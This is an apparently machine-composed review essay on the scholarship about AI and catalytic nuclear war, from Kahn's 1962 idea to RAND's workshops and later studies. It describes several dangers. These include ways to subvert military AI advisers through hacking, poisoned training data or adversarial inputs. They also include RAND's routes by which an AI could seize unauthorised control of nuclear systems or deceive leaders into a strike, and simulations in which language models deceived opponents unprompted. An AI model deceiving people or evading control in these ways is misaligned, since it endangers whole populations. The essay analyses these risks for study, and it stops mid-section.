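# AI and Catalytic Nuclear War: The Scholarship Since 2018

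## Catalytic nuclear war and the terms of the debate

A catalytic nuclear war is one that a third party deliberately provokes between two nuclear-armed states. The third party can be a state, a proxy working for one, or a group with no state behind it. Suppose that states B and C are nuclear-armed rivals, and that state A would gain if they fought. Hackers working for A forge a video in which B's generals plan a surprise attack on C, and plant it where C's intelligence analysts will find it. C believes the video and strikes first. B, which had planned no attack, sees unprovoked aggression and strikes back. If the exchange ends in the use of nuclear weapons, it is a catalytic nuclear war. The wider term, catalytic escalation, also covers provoked clashes that stop short of nuclear use. James Johnson, the political scientist who has done most to revive the idea, sketches a similar plot in an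 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He traces the name to chemistry, where a catalyst sets off a reaction without being consumed.

### A Cold War idea

Concern about catalytic nuclear war began with the spread of nuclear weapons. By the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies faced pressure to study what was then called the "fourth country" problem, the prospect that more states would follow the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain in acquiring the weapons. The agencies completed their first estimate of the problem in June 1957, according to the National Security Archive (2005). One fear was that a small or new nuclear power would provoke a war between the superpowers. Anna Péczeli (2023), in *How do non-state entities … impact escalation and deterrence?*, written at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory for the US nuclear command, credits the concept to Donald Kobe's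 *A theory of catalytic war* (1962), but the strategist Herman Kahn was using the term in the same year.

Kahn (1962), in *Some Problems in the Near Future*, asked how a nation should react if submarine-launched missiles destroyed two of its cities. The nation presumably could not tell which of several navies had fired. If one country was the obvious suspect, it would be safer for another country to launch the attack. Kahn added that suitcase bombs would let private groups try the same thing.

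The word "catalytic" had a second meaning at the time, which can confuse readers of the older texts. Time's *Nuclear Proliferation*, a magazine essay from the 1960s, describes a "catalytic" attack as one that a small power launches to force a bigger one to come to its defence, and reports that the French had used this idea to justify their own nuclear force. Such an attack doesn't require deceiving anyone about who launched it. The same essay mentions a novel, *Commander-1*, in which China smuggles bombs into New York and Moscow and each superpower blames the other. Recent writing on AI uses "catalytic" in the sense illustrated by the novel.

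At least one government took the danger seriously. At the arms talks of 1970, the Soviet delegate, Vladimir Semenov, asked for measures against war through "provocative attack by a third party". According to the notes to Gerard Smith's May 1970 letter to President Nixon, Semenov's only concrete example was a geographic limit on patrols by missile submarines, the weapon in Kahn's puzzle. Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, told the Soviet ambassador that a Soviet note on the subject came close to suggesting an alliance against countries that committed provocative acts. In Kissinger's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the ambassador replies that Moscow wanted an agreement on provocative attack and would not haggle over its clauses. Kissinger expected little trouble with technical arrangements for notifying each other of accidents. Political cooperation against provocative attack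 was harder, since it would have changed the post-war order.

No catalytic nuclear war ever occurred, and many came to think the scheme was unworkable. Péczeli attributes this doubt to the severe retaliation a plotter could expect if the superpowers identified it, and to better early-warning systems and a direct line between Washington and Moscow, which made the deception difficult. Péczeli adds that these reasons matter less to a group that wants chaos and does not care about surviving. Péczeli's account of the doubts relies on *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (Johnson, 2021), which argues that AI has made the idea plausible again. The two accounts of Cold War scepticism are therefore not independent, and the Soviet position in 1970 suggests that the scepticism was not universal.

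### Four kinds of escalation

In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI, the peace research institute in Stockholm, set out the usual classification of escalation into three kinds.

Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it. For example, a state losing a conventional war might fire a nuclear weapon to halt the enemy's advance.

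Inadvertent escalation occurs when a state's deliberate act crosses a rival's threshold and the state did not expect it to. Suppose B, in a conventional war with C, bombs a missile launcher it believes is conventional. The launcher carries nuclear missiles, and C concludes that B has begun to destroy C's nuclear forces.

Accidental escalation follows from a mistake, a malfunction or an unauthorised act. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and did not report an attack. If Soviet leaders had believed the alarm and launched, the resulting war would have been accidental.

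Each of these needs only two states, whereas catalytic escalation also needs a third party with a motive. If an outsider had put the missiles on Petrov's screen in the hope of a Soviet launch, he would have seen the same thing, but the risk would have been of a different kind. Improving a sensor can make malfunctions rarer, but an adversary will study the improved sensor and look for another way to deceive it. An estimate of catalytic risk therefore also depends on who would want such a war, whether they could stage the provocation, and whether they could expect to escape blame. The long record of false alarms shows that warning systems err and that people sometimes believe them, but it does not show that an outsider can produce a convincing error on purpose.

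Motive also decides borderline cases. The SIPRI researchers note that Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Ukraine is a third party to the nuclear rivalry between Russia and the United States, and it attacked equipment that Russia uses in that rivalry. But Ukraine was fighting its own war with Russia, so the strikes would count as catalytic only if their purpose had been to start a conflict between the two nuclear powers. Kahn drew a different line, treating separately what he called the agent-provocateur problem, in which a large power fakes a missile launch by a small one as an excuse to disarm it. That is a false flag, an operation made to look like someone else's work, but the power that fakes the launch is one of the two parties to the conflict that follows.

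Usage in the literature is looser than this. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, groups accidental, inadvertent and catalytic escalation together as unintentional, and Johnson writes of "catalyzing accidental nuclear confrontation". Those terms fit B and C, since neither wanted the war, but they do not fit A. Other schemes have no category for catalytic war. Péczeli adopts one from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research that divides nuclear use into doctrinal, escalatory, unauthorised and accidental, and so has to split third-party manipulation between escalatory and accidental use. A count of risks based on such a scheme can easily leave out the third party.

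### How a warning reaches a leader

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, links, people and procedures through which a state warns and orders its nuclear forces. In the American system, infrared satellites would normally give the first sign of an attack by detecting the heat of missile engines soon after launch. Some minutes later, ground radars should detect the missiles or their warheads. The radars provide an independent check because they work on a different physical principle, so something that causes a false alarm in the satellites, such as sunlight glinting off clouds, should not cause one in the radars. Crews at a warning centre compare the reports and tell commanders how confident they are in them. If the alarm stands, senior officers brief the president in an emergency conference and describe the options. The president chooses one and confirms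 his or her identity with a code, and the order goes out as a short encrypted message to the missile, submarine and bomber crews.

All this happens while the missiles are in the air. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast can take less than half that.

Launch on warning is a posture in which a state may fire its missiles on the strength of sensor reports, before any warhead lands. Its attraction is that the missiles leave before the attack can destroy them. The cost is time, and a simple sum shows how much:

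time to decide = flight time − time to detect and assess − time to send and carry out the order

If detection and assessment take eight minutes and transmission and launch take seven (illustrative figures), a leader has fifteen minutes to decide during a thirty-minute missile flight and none during a twelve-minute one. A state that waits for the first detonation loses some of its weapons, but it learns for certain that the attack is real and gains hours or days to work out who was responsible. A cable published by the National Security Archive shows that in May 1970 American negotiators were already preparing to tell the Soviet side that neither country should feel compelled to rely on launch on warning.

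The posture is far from universal. SIPRI's researchers write that Russia and the United States keep deployed forces ready to launch within minutes. They report that France has no launch-on-warning policy or capability, and that China and India, which have pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. States also differ in how many people a deceiver would have to convince. According to the same researchers, the leader alone decides in France, Russia and the United States, while China may require a collective body's approval.

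Launch on warning is of limited use to a third party trying to provoke a nuclear war, because only a report of incoming missiles starts the half-hour clock. Infrared satellites do not pick up a forged video or a drone attack on a warship. The third party would have to corrupt the warning data or, more slowly, push two rivals into a crisis in which each expects the other to fire. Péczeli thinks it remains very difficult to penetrate an NC3 system and launch a weapon, and considers it more plausible that outsiders would exploit an existing crisis by manipulating what the two sides believe. This judgement is drawn from the literature and has not been tested, but it fits the way the systems work.

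Entanglement, in which conventional and nuclear forces share launchers, bases, sensors or command links, creates more opportunities for the slower route. American early-warning satellites detect both conventional and nuclear missile attacks, and Russia's Iskander launcher can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. A cyberattack on such a satellite might be the start of a conventional campaign or the first step in a nuclear strike, and the victim could not be sure which. Entanglement is chiefly a problem between two rivals, as with the bombed launcher described earlier, but a third party could also exploit it. It could make one side fear for its nuclear forces without interfering with a purely nuclear system.

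### Stability, and the machines that advise

How much that fear matters depends on whether the victim has a secure second strike, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. SIPRI defines strategic stability as a situation in which nuclear-armed states have no incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. The University of Illinois' *Some Nuclear War Terms and Definitions* instead ties strategic stability to each side's assurance that it could destroy the other even after being attacked, and uses "crisis stability" for the absence of a reason to strike first in a crisis. The two conditions usually go together, because a state sure of its second strike has little to gain from rushing to strike.

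This assurance also helps protect a state against a catalytic plot, because a state whose submarines will survive any attack has time to find out who was behind a provocation. A state with a few exposed missiles may believe it will lose them if it waits to investigate. The SIPRI researchers expect large and varied arsenals to stay fairly secure in the near term, even against AI-assisted targeting, but think smaller ones, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, are in more danger. If they are right, a plot that would fail against Washington and Moscow might have a better chance against a state with a smaller arsenal.

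AI's role in this debate is mostly advisory. Just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have said explicitly that they intend to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Those statements leave open what information the humans will rely on. Some of it may come from decision-support systems, which are software that gathers or interprets information, or recommends actions, for a human decision-maker. Such a system may map reports of troop movements, estimate whether the movements mean an attack, or propose a response. With each step beyond mapping, the leader relies more on the software's interpretation of the evidence.

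Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It is older than machine learning, and air-defence crews have had to contend with it for decades. Even an operator who understands a system thoroughly may have too little time or too much data to check its output. In a catalytic plot, the bias would help the deceiver because analysts would be more likely to believe a forgery that the software had failed to detect. The bias can also lead people to dismiss a genuine warning that the system flags as a probable fake.

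### The literature since 2018

The scholarship on AI and catalytic nuclear war is small, and much of it is by Johnson or draws on his work. In 2018 the think tank RAND published the findings of its workshops on AI and the risk of nuclear war. Johnson's article followed in 2021, and his book came later. A review published by the Arms Control Association credits the book with adding "a new dimension" of catalytic war to the subject. Péczeli's 2023 paper focuses on non-state actors but takes its four modern risk factors (information complexity, automation of NC3, disinformation and the growing number of nuclear rivalries) from Johnson's article. A few sceptics hold that AI adds little to the danger. Most of the much larger literature on AI and nuclear risk concerns accidents and misjudgements between two rivals. James Acton's 2018 article on entanglement, a standard reference in that literature,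 concerns inadvertent war, and SIPRI (2026) still cites it in a paper on escalation across several military domains. SIPRI's 2025 study covers hacked systems, biased advice and threatened second strikes, all within the three-part scheme that has no category for a war provoked by a third party.

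## RAND's workshops on AI and the risk of nuclear war

In May and June 2017, RAND brought nuclear-security specialists and AI researchers together for three workshops and asked them how AI might make nuclear war more or less likely by 2040. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn reported the results in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (April 2018). They described weaknesses in military AI that a third party could try to exploit, though catalytic war was not their subject.

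### Three workshops

The first workshop met at RAND's office in Santa Monica on 1 May, with 16 participants, many of them RAND researchers. The organisers thought the shape of world politics easier to predict than the progress of AI, so they began with politics and gave the group four scenarios:

- New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, collapses, and Russia gains a significant nuclear advantage over the United States by the early 2030s.
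- China gradually builds its arsenal up to parity with the other two.
- Pakistan uses tactical nuclear weapons to make an invading Indian force withdraw.
- A collapsing North Korean regime lashes out at South Korea, Japan and China, and the region is devastated.

Parts of the first two have since happened. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor, and Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes a world of three nuclear "peers". India and Pakistan fought for several days in May 2025, but with conventional weapons.

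Participants filled in the details of each country's forces and looked for places where AI might be attractive. They seemed to agree that adding advanced AI to these forces would be destabilising. They also supposed that every destabilising technology has a stabilising counter, an idea that the next group developed further.

That group met in San Francisco on 25 May. Of its 19 members, seven worked in AI, five in national security, three in both and four in neither. They split over whether AI could find and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. A subgroup made up mostly of nuclear specialists concluded that it could. Another subgroup disagreed because it believed that almost any system that learns from data can be fooled, so states would always be able to hide their launchers from it. This subgroup included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network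 learns to make fakes that a second cannot tell from the real thing.

At the last workshop, on 9 June in Arlington, Virginia, 15 people discussed these problems, including officials from the US Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the State Department. Asked how they would stop an enemy from tracking American forces with AI, they proposed attacking the sensors and communication links rather than the AI itself. They reached no consensus on adversarial fakes, possibly because few of them knew the technique. Most doubted that arms control could work for AI, and many thought it impossible or achievable only by extreme measures, such as interning AI researchers.

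Geist and Lohn name none of the participants and report no votes or probabilities, so readers cannot tell how many people held each view. Such workshops record what specialists find plausible, and these specialists were not a representative sample. Geist and Lohn say the AI engineers who attended were probably more interested in safety than is typical of their field.

### Complacents, Alarmists and Subversionists

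Geist and Lohn concentrated on a future in which AI becomes much more capable, whether suddenly or gradually, but still makes mistakes. They set aside the possibility that AI would stall, because little would change, and the possibility that it would become superintelligent, because it would then save or destroy humanity and nuclear strategy would hardly matter. They sorted opinion about the future they studied into three camps.

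The Complacents expected AI to make little difference beyond some gains in efficiency and transparency. They tended to think more about engineering than strategy. They held that even by 2040 an AI could not collect enough data about an enemy's forces or reliably tell real missiles from decoys. They thought advising on escalation was even harder, because the relevant facts are so varied that a machine able to outperform humans at it would have to outperform them at nearly everything. That argument is reassuring only while AI remains well short of general human ability. Some of today's sceptics take a similar view to the Complacents.

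The Alarmists feared that AI would expose nuclear forces that are now safe, or otherwise upset the present balance. Some wanted to keep algorithms out of nuclear decisions altogether. A few had worked on earlier attempts to automate such judgements and remembered that the programs were inept and could not weigh the emotional and ethical side of a decision. The Alarmists added that an AI can do harm even if it doesn't work, because a state that believes its rival can find all its missiles may build more of them or fire first.

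The Subversionists started from the premise that people can easily deceive AI. Subversion means making an AI system err by hacking it, corrupting its training data or manipulating what it is shown. This could be stabilising, because a state that knows how to fool its rival's tracking system can trust its own second strike again. But it could also tempt a state to attack if that state believes it can blind its rival's warning system.

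Geist and Lohn found disagreement within each profession at the workshops. In San Francisco, the subgroup that believed AI could do the tracking was made up mostly of nuclear specialists. A popular account from the World Economic Forum, *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war*, divides the opinions by profession more neatly than the study supports, with AI experts doubting the technology and nuclear strategists replying that it need not work perfectly.

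### Tracking mobile missile launchers

Geist and Lohn examined two cases in detail. The first concerns missiles carried on trucks or trains, on which Russia and China rely heavily for their second strike. An enemy that does not know where the launchers are must bombard the whole area they patrol. American planners have wanted a better method for decades. In the late 1980s, a research project called the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment tried to use the AI of the time to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombing Soviet mobile missiles.

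Finding a launcher is only half of the problem, because it can drive away while the weapon is in the air. Suppose it moves at speed v, and the weapon arrives a time t after the last update on its position. The launcher may then be anywhere in a circle of radius vt. If one weapon destroys everything within a radius r, and r is smaller than vt, simple geometry gives a minimum:

weapons needed ≥ (vt / r)²

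A launcher travelling at 30 kilometres an hour (an illustrative speed) could be anywhere within about 79 square kilometres after a weapon has been in flight for ten minutes, but within only about 7 after three. Attacking from nearby therefore makes the launcher much easier to hit, whereas better image recognition does not shorten the weapon's flight.

RAND's own model, which also allows for limits in sensing and image processing, supports the same conclusion. With a ten-minute flight from a submarine, covering one launcher takes three 475-kiloton W88 warheads or five 100-kiloton W76 warheads. One or two accurate nuclear cruise missiles fired from close by could be enough. From a few minutes away, even conventional weapons might be enough, and a threat to use them is more credible. The model comes from unpublished research, so outsiders cannot check its assumptions.

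An attacker would thus need forces close to the launchers, and its chance to strike would last only minutes. The defender would see those forces gathering on its borders and might conclude that it had to use its missiles or lose them. Geist and Lohn see some hope in the attacker's need to be close, since states could make a verifiable agreement to keep such weapons at a distance.

Their larger point is that AI may destabilise when it works "just well enough to feed uncertainty", and they suggest that a nearly effective capability might be even more dangerous than one that works. They explain the first claim well. The defender cannot measure how good the tracking system is and has to plan for the worst, and the attacker can exploit that fear in a crisis without firing anything. The second claim is less well supported, because a state that knew for certain that its launchers were exposed would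 also have a reason to fire early, and the model does not address how leaders would react.

The study's main evidence that fear of a capability can change policy comes from Russia. Geist and Lohn interpret Status-6, a nuclear-powered underwater drone with a huge warhead, as Moscow's insurance against American missile defences and a disarming strike. They interpret the Sarmat, a large silo-based missile, in a similar way. A missile in a silo is easier to hit than one on a truck, so Russia might have to launch the Sarmat while an attack was under way. If that reading is right, fear of having its missiles tracked has already pushed Russia towards launching early, which would make it easier for a third party to trigger a war with a false warning.

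### The trusted adviser

The second case is a decision-support system that advises leaders on escalation. Geist and Lohn thought it unlikely that the United States would connect AI directly to its launchers, but a system could influence leaders without that connection. In 2017 the program AlphaGo had just beaten the world's best Go player. They thought that by 2040 an AI might play parts of a military wargame better than any human, and that commanders would then rate its suggestions at least as highly as those of human advisers.

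They worried that this trust would be unearned. People who let software choose their route to work might grow comfortable with its advice on war, although the two tasks have little in common. Nobody has ever fought a nuclear exchange, so there is no real data to train on, though Geist and Lohn concede that human strategists have the same handicap. In war, unlike in navigation, someone also gains if the software fails. Some participants were sure that leaders would never let a computer influence such a decision, while others could easily imagine it. Their views seemed to differ by age.

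An enemy could subvert the AI adviser in three ways. It could hack the system, changing the AI itself, the data going into it, or the answer before it reaches the screen. It could tamper with the training data, through an insider or by planting false examples in public sources. A state could even behave misleadingly for years so that the AI learned a false precedent. Finally, an enemy could manipulate what the trained AI observes, without tampering with the system.

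The third route has the clearest experimental support. Researchers had made changes to images that people could not see but that led an AI to put the images in whatever category the researchers chose. In *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, an article published the same month, Lohn and Geist (2018) mention an everyday equivalent, the way a vehicle is painted before it is photographed. An attacker can do this without access to the AI, so guarding the system closely is not a full defence.

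Deceiving an AI system that gives nuclear advice would be much harder than deceiving one that recognises pictures. An enemy might have to move its forces in a particular pattern or issue statements in a particular order, and it might not know what other information the system was using. Geist and Lohn say only that such deception is possible "at least in principle". Their argument about defence is stronger. Testers can check a system only against attacks they have thought of. This is a problem for every weapon a military fields, but the failures these attacks cause in AI systems are also hard to notice as they happen.

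The study also describes possible good outcomes. Participants expected the danger to be greatest just after a new capability arrived, before anyone understood its limits, and to decline later. A reliable AI could reduce false alarms like the one Petrov faced in 1983, although a state confident that it could predict escalation might take more risks. Geist and Lohn also suggest "radical transparency", in which a state shares its advisory algorithm with its rival so that each knows what would provoke the other. They admit that the rival might use its copy to find ways around the system. Any third party that obtained a copy could do the same.

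### What carries over to a third party

The study contains no false-flag attack and no scenario in which a third party sets two nuclear powers against each other. In the fourth scenario, North Korea attacks its neighbours itself, in the regime's last war. Geist and Lohn come closest to catalytic war when they discuss overlapping rivalries. For instance, an American system for tracking a small nuclear state's launchers would alarm Russia and China, which would expect the technology to improve until it threatened them too. But no one in this example is trying to start a war between the others.

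The study's description of a multipolar nuclear world is still useful for catalytic theory. Lohn and Geist point out that in the 1970s four of the five declared nuclear powers mainly targeted the fifth, the Soviet Union, while today nine states are involved in several rivalries at once. More rivalries mean more pairs of states that someone might want to set against each other, and more suspects after an incident.

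The other is the account of subversion, though its examples don't quite fit a catalytic plot. In Geist and Lohn's examples, an enemy wants the AI to miss an attack. It might believe it had found a pattern of launches that the AI would classify as safe even with the missiles on their way. A catalytic plotter needs the opposite error, a false alarm. The image experiments suggest that an attacker can cause either kind of error in a classifier. In nuclear warning, however, people and independent sensors check an alarm before anyone acts on it, whereas a missed attack may give them nothing to check.

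An outside state also has fewer ways to mislead an AI than the rival that the AI is watching. The rival can use its own troops and statements. State A mostly cannot use its own behaviour this way, because it cannot order B's army to move in order to deceive C. It would have to forge evidence of movement, break into the system, or plant false examples in data that C collects from public sources, and these methods require skilled forgery or hacking.

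### The forecasts for 2040 in late 2026

Geist and Lohn thought it reasonable to expect that by 2040 AI would advise on at least some parts of decisions about escalation. Calabria (2026), in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, writes that the forecast has been "largely borne out", because the major powers increasingly use AI in nuclear command systems to improve information flows, awareness of events and cybersecurity. Daryl Kimball sees the same trend in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), and warns that commanders under pressure may receive menus of options written by an algorithm.

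But sorting information is a smaller job than advising on escalation. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) writes that American early warning still relies on semi-automated technology, and that advances could give AI a bigger role in processing and presenting warnings. The forecast has 14 years to run and looks well on course, but Calabria's evidence does not show any state using AI to advise its leader on whether to launch.

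AI capabilities have advanced faster than the military uses of AI that governments acknowledge. Geist and Lohn expected AI to progress from Go to the computer game StarCraft, and then to stages of a wargame. In the simulations of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), general-purpose language models played national leaders through whole nuclear crises. The Irregular Warfare Center identifies the models as GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, and reports that all three deceived their opponents without being told to. The experiment did not establish that the models play better than human strategists, which was Geist and Lohn's condition for trusting AI, but it does suggest that the technical part of their forecast was cautious.

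People have already trusted AI without proof that it is reliable. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed for CNN, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that the military began planning to intercept the ship. Biddle (2026) writes in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had produced the report with a language model, and that it was wrong. Officials found the mistake shortly before the planned operation, according to Mehta (2026) in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*. The later articles retell CNN's story, so they don't confirm it independently.

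The episode is close to what Geist and Lohn feared, although no leader was considering a nuclear launch and people caught the error. It happened even though no one had shown that the software was good at the task. The AI's false report reached operational planning between two nuclear-armed states, but nobody had planted it, so the episode is a partial precedent for catalytic war.

Their 2018 prediction that subversion would remain effective "for a long time to come" has held up best. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) refers to extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate frontier systems, and warns that leaders who overlook this may rely on AI too much in a crisis. Today's models are far more capable than the image classifiers of 2017, but they can still be deceived.

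The two cases may also be connected in a way the 2018 study did not develop. Horowitz (2026) argues, while stressing that these are early days, that states confident in their second strike are less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways that speed up escalation. If so, a state that fears for its launchers would also be the one most tempted to install an AI adviser that makes hasty recommendations. It would then be more vulnerable to a third party's provocation, because it would have less time to investigate and a less reliable system for interpreting what happened.

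### Geist on hiding from the machines

Outsiders can't easily judge how well AI can now track mobile missiles, since states have good reasons to keep this secret. In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), Geist concluded that the side hiding the missiles has the advantage. Lin (2025) sets out the argument in *More Data Is Not the Answer*. Many analysts, including Johnson, had written that AI and abundant sensors could make nuclear forces much easier to find. Geist gives two reasons for thinking that more data will not "lift the fog of war".

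First, the data may be false: a report of troop movements may be disinformation, or a sensor may be faulty. An analyst needs a theory of what is reliable to decide which reports to discount, and a theory drawn from the same data would have the same problem. If the theory is wrong, adding a computer makes the result worse.

The second reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how much work a problem requires. Many different situations on the ground could produce the same sensor readings. More readings rule some of them out, but they also give the computer more to reconcile, and in the hardest cases the work grows faster than anyone can add computing power. The answer may then arrive after the launchers have moved, when it is no longer useful.

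Lin accepts this with two qualifications. The result applies to the worst case, and ordinary situations may be much easier. A computer can also give an approximate answer, provided its designers understand the problem well enough to simplify it safely. Both qualifications seem weaker against an opponent who is trying to deceive, because that opponent has a strong incentive to look for situations the system handles badly and simplifications its designers got wrong.

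Geist also argues that a state whose missiles become easier to find will respond with decoys, jamming and other countermeasures, as bomber crews did when radar appeared. The state knows its own forces better than the attacker does and can test its countermeasures on them, so AI may help the hider more than the seeker. Karadeniz (2025), in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, considers "fog-of-war machines" one of the book's most inventive ideas. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites the book as a cautious contribution to the debate over whether AI will transform deterrence. But according to the publisher's summary of Geist's *Deterrence under uncertainty*, AI could have a huge effect on stability even if retaliatory forces stay safe.

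The book's argument has mixed implications for catalytic war. If nuclear forces remain easier to hide than to find, states keep a secure second strike, which gives them time to investigate. But the same reasoning implies that no amount of AI will reliably distinguish a true picture of events from a planted one, so a state could be safe from a disarming strike and still be badly misinformed about who had attacked it.

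### RAND's study of extinction risk

In 2025 a different RAND team returned to AI and nuclear war as part of a wider study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the work with an engineer and a mathematician, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article in Scientific American. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to refute it with nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and changes to the climate. They asked whether an AI could cause extinction by these means, leaving aside whether it would try.

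The nuclear scenario did not refute the hypothesis. The team concluded that even if an AI fired all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, blast, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. People are too numerous and scattered for the warheads to hit everyone directly, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. Across its three scenarios, the team found that an AI would need four things to wipe out humanity: the goal of doing so, control of the key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep running without human support.

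The study also considers how an AI might bring about nuclear use. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) summarises three routes. A government might deliberately put AI into the decision-making chain. An AI might gain unauthorised control of nuclear systems, probably through computer networks, at a future time when safeguards were weak. Or it might deceive the people in charge. "Soft" deception would use messages about an adversary to persuade leaders that a nuclear strike is necessary, and "hard" deception would use manipulated technical data or signals.

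The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, argues in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that RAND's headline conclusion obscures its worrying findings. It notes that RAND's researchers treated deception and unauthorised control as serious risks, and dismissed them as extinction threats only because a single nuclear winter would probably not kill everyone. The group also argues that an AI could take power without killing most people, a point relevant to its disagreement with RAND but not to catalytic war.

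The objection about the standard of proof matters here. Vermeer accepts that a nuclear war started by AI would be cataclysmic, so the finding that some people would survive is not evidence of how likely such a war is. The deception route comes closer to a catalytic plot than anything in the 2018 study, because the AI stands outside the two governments and gives one of them false information about the other. If a human plotter replaced the AI, soft deception would be the forged video of the generals planning an attack, and hard deception would be the false missile track on a warning screen.

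## The argument that a third party could hijack an autonomous weapon

The forged video and the false missile track both depict hostile acts that never happened. A third party could instead stage a real attack by taking control of one rival's weapon. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, and the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green raise this possibility in *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019), a long paper on automation and nuclear stability. They were already discussing a draft in January 2018, three months before RAND published its study. They give catalytic escalation little more than a paragraph, so readers have to work out many of the steps themselves.

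### A real drone on a false mission

In this scenario, two nuclear-armed states are fighting a limited conventional war. A third party hostile to both expects to gain if the war escalates. It hacks an autonomous system one side has deployed and uses it to attack targets that side had so far avoided.

Suppose B and C are fighting over a border, and B's armed drones attack only C's front-line artillery. Hackers working for A break into the software that directs the drones and give one of them a new target, an early-warning radar deep inside C. The drone destroys the radar, and C has to decide whether B has begun an attack on C's nuclear forces. If C responds by striking a similar site in B, the war expands in a way that neither side chose.

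The authors think a third party would do best to act when the fighting was already intense, because C would then have very little time to work out who was behind the strike and what it meant, and the hijacker would be more likely to stay anonymous.

A hijacked drone has an advantage over a forgery because the wreckage really is B's, so even a careful examination would point to the wrong culprit. But the plot can fail in more ways. A has to get into the system, keep B from noticing in time, and pick a target that C regards as strategic. C then has to blame B and retaliate before B can explain. B has strong reason to tell C that it lost control of the drone, but C may not believe it, because a guilty B would say the same.

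Horowitz and colleagues write that unfamiliarity with autonomous systems, the faster pace of fighting, and poor information about the other side's intentions and capabilities would make the danger worse.

Unfamiliarity matters because C's commanders may be unable to tell a hijacking from a malfunction or a deliberate order. Even a system's owners can misjudge it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews made the final decision to fire, but they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radars. Unfamiliarity could also help. The paper suggests that leaders who think automation is unreliable may be more cautious in a crisis, and such leaders might accept that B's drone had malfunctioned.

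The argument about speed is weaker than it looks, because a drone strike does not force leaders to respond within half an hour, as a missile attack does, even if automated forces may fight faster than people can follow. C's leaders can take a day to respond, unless they fear that their missiles will be attacked next or they have already delegated the response to field commanders or machines. The authors themselves think that automated analysis could sometimes give leaders more time.

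Poor information is much older than AI. Kahn's puzzle of the unidentified submarine depended on it in 1962.

### No crew to object

Autonomy matters here mainly because nobody is on board. Someone who sent false orders to a piloted bomber would also have to deceive its crew. The crew might question an order to hit a radar far from the front, notice that the aircraft was off course, or refuse to attack. They could also testify afterwards about the orders they received. A remotely piloted drone has no crew, but its operator may still see that it is heading for the wrong place, whereas an autonomous weapon may have nobody watching it.

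Horowitz and colleagues argue that an adversary could potentially take control of an uncrewed aircraft or vessel carrying nuclear weapons, because nobody would be aboard to disable it or physically cut off its critical systems. As evidence that such takeovers are possible, they note that security researchers had remotely taken control of a car's steering and brakes. Cutting the craft's communications would close some routes to a hacker, but malicious software could still get in through maintenance equipment on the ground, and the owner would no longer be able to call the craft back.

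None of this requires modern AI. In this argument, "autonomous system" generally means older software that follows rules written by people. Machine learning would also make these systems vulnerable to altered images, a weakness Geist and Lohn described.

### Why the escalation starts with conventional weapons

The authors argue that the first escalation would occur in the conventional fighting. They call the hijacking of a nuclear-armed drone "less likely" and expect states to accept autonomy in conventional weapons more readily than in nuclear ones. They quote General Robin Rand, then head of the US Air Force command for nuclear bombers and missiles, who said in 2016 that the new B-21 bomber would have a crew and that this was particularly important for nuclear missions.

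Because of entanglement, conventional weapons can still threaten nuclear forces. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) warn in the SIPRI study *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that AI-enabled conventional weapons could target nuclear command systems, and that even states without nuclear weapons could use them.

The step from there to nuclear use is the least developed part of the argument. Horowitz and colleagues describe a "slippery slope" from crisis to conventional conflict to nuclear war, but they don't say what would push leaders from one stage to the next. In their reading of history, accidents have often raised tensions between countries but have not led to escalation. That history is only a partial guide to hijacking, because a hijacker would choose the target and the moment to do the most damage.

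The authors write that automation's overall effect on nuclear stability "remains to be seen", though "the potential risks are large". Automation could make warning faster and routine tasks more reliable, and drones that stay in the air for days could make a second strike more secure. The authors also doubt that AI will let a state find and destroy an enemy's whole arsenal. They think the outcome depends on where a military uses automation, how engineers design it and how well operators understand it.

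### Diverted and straying drones

Parts of the scenario have happened. India and Pakistan used drones against each other in their 2025 conflict, and elsewhere drones have flown into third countries after someone interfered with their navigation.

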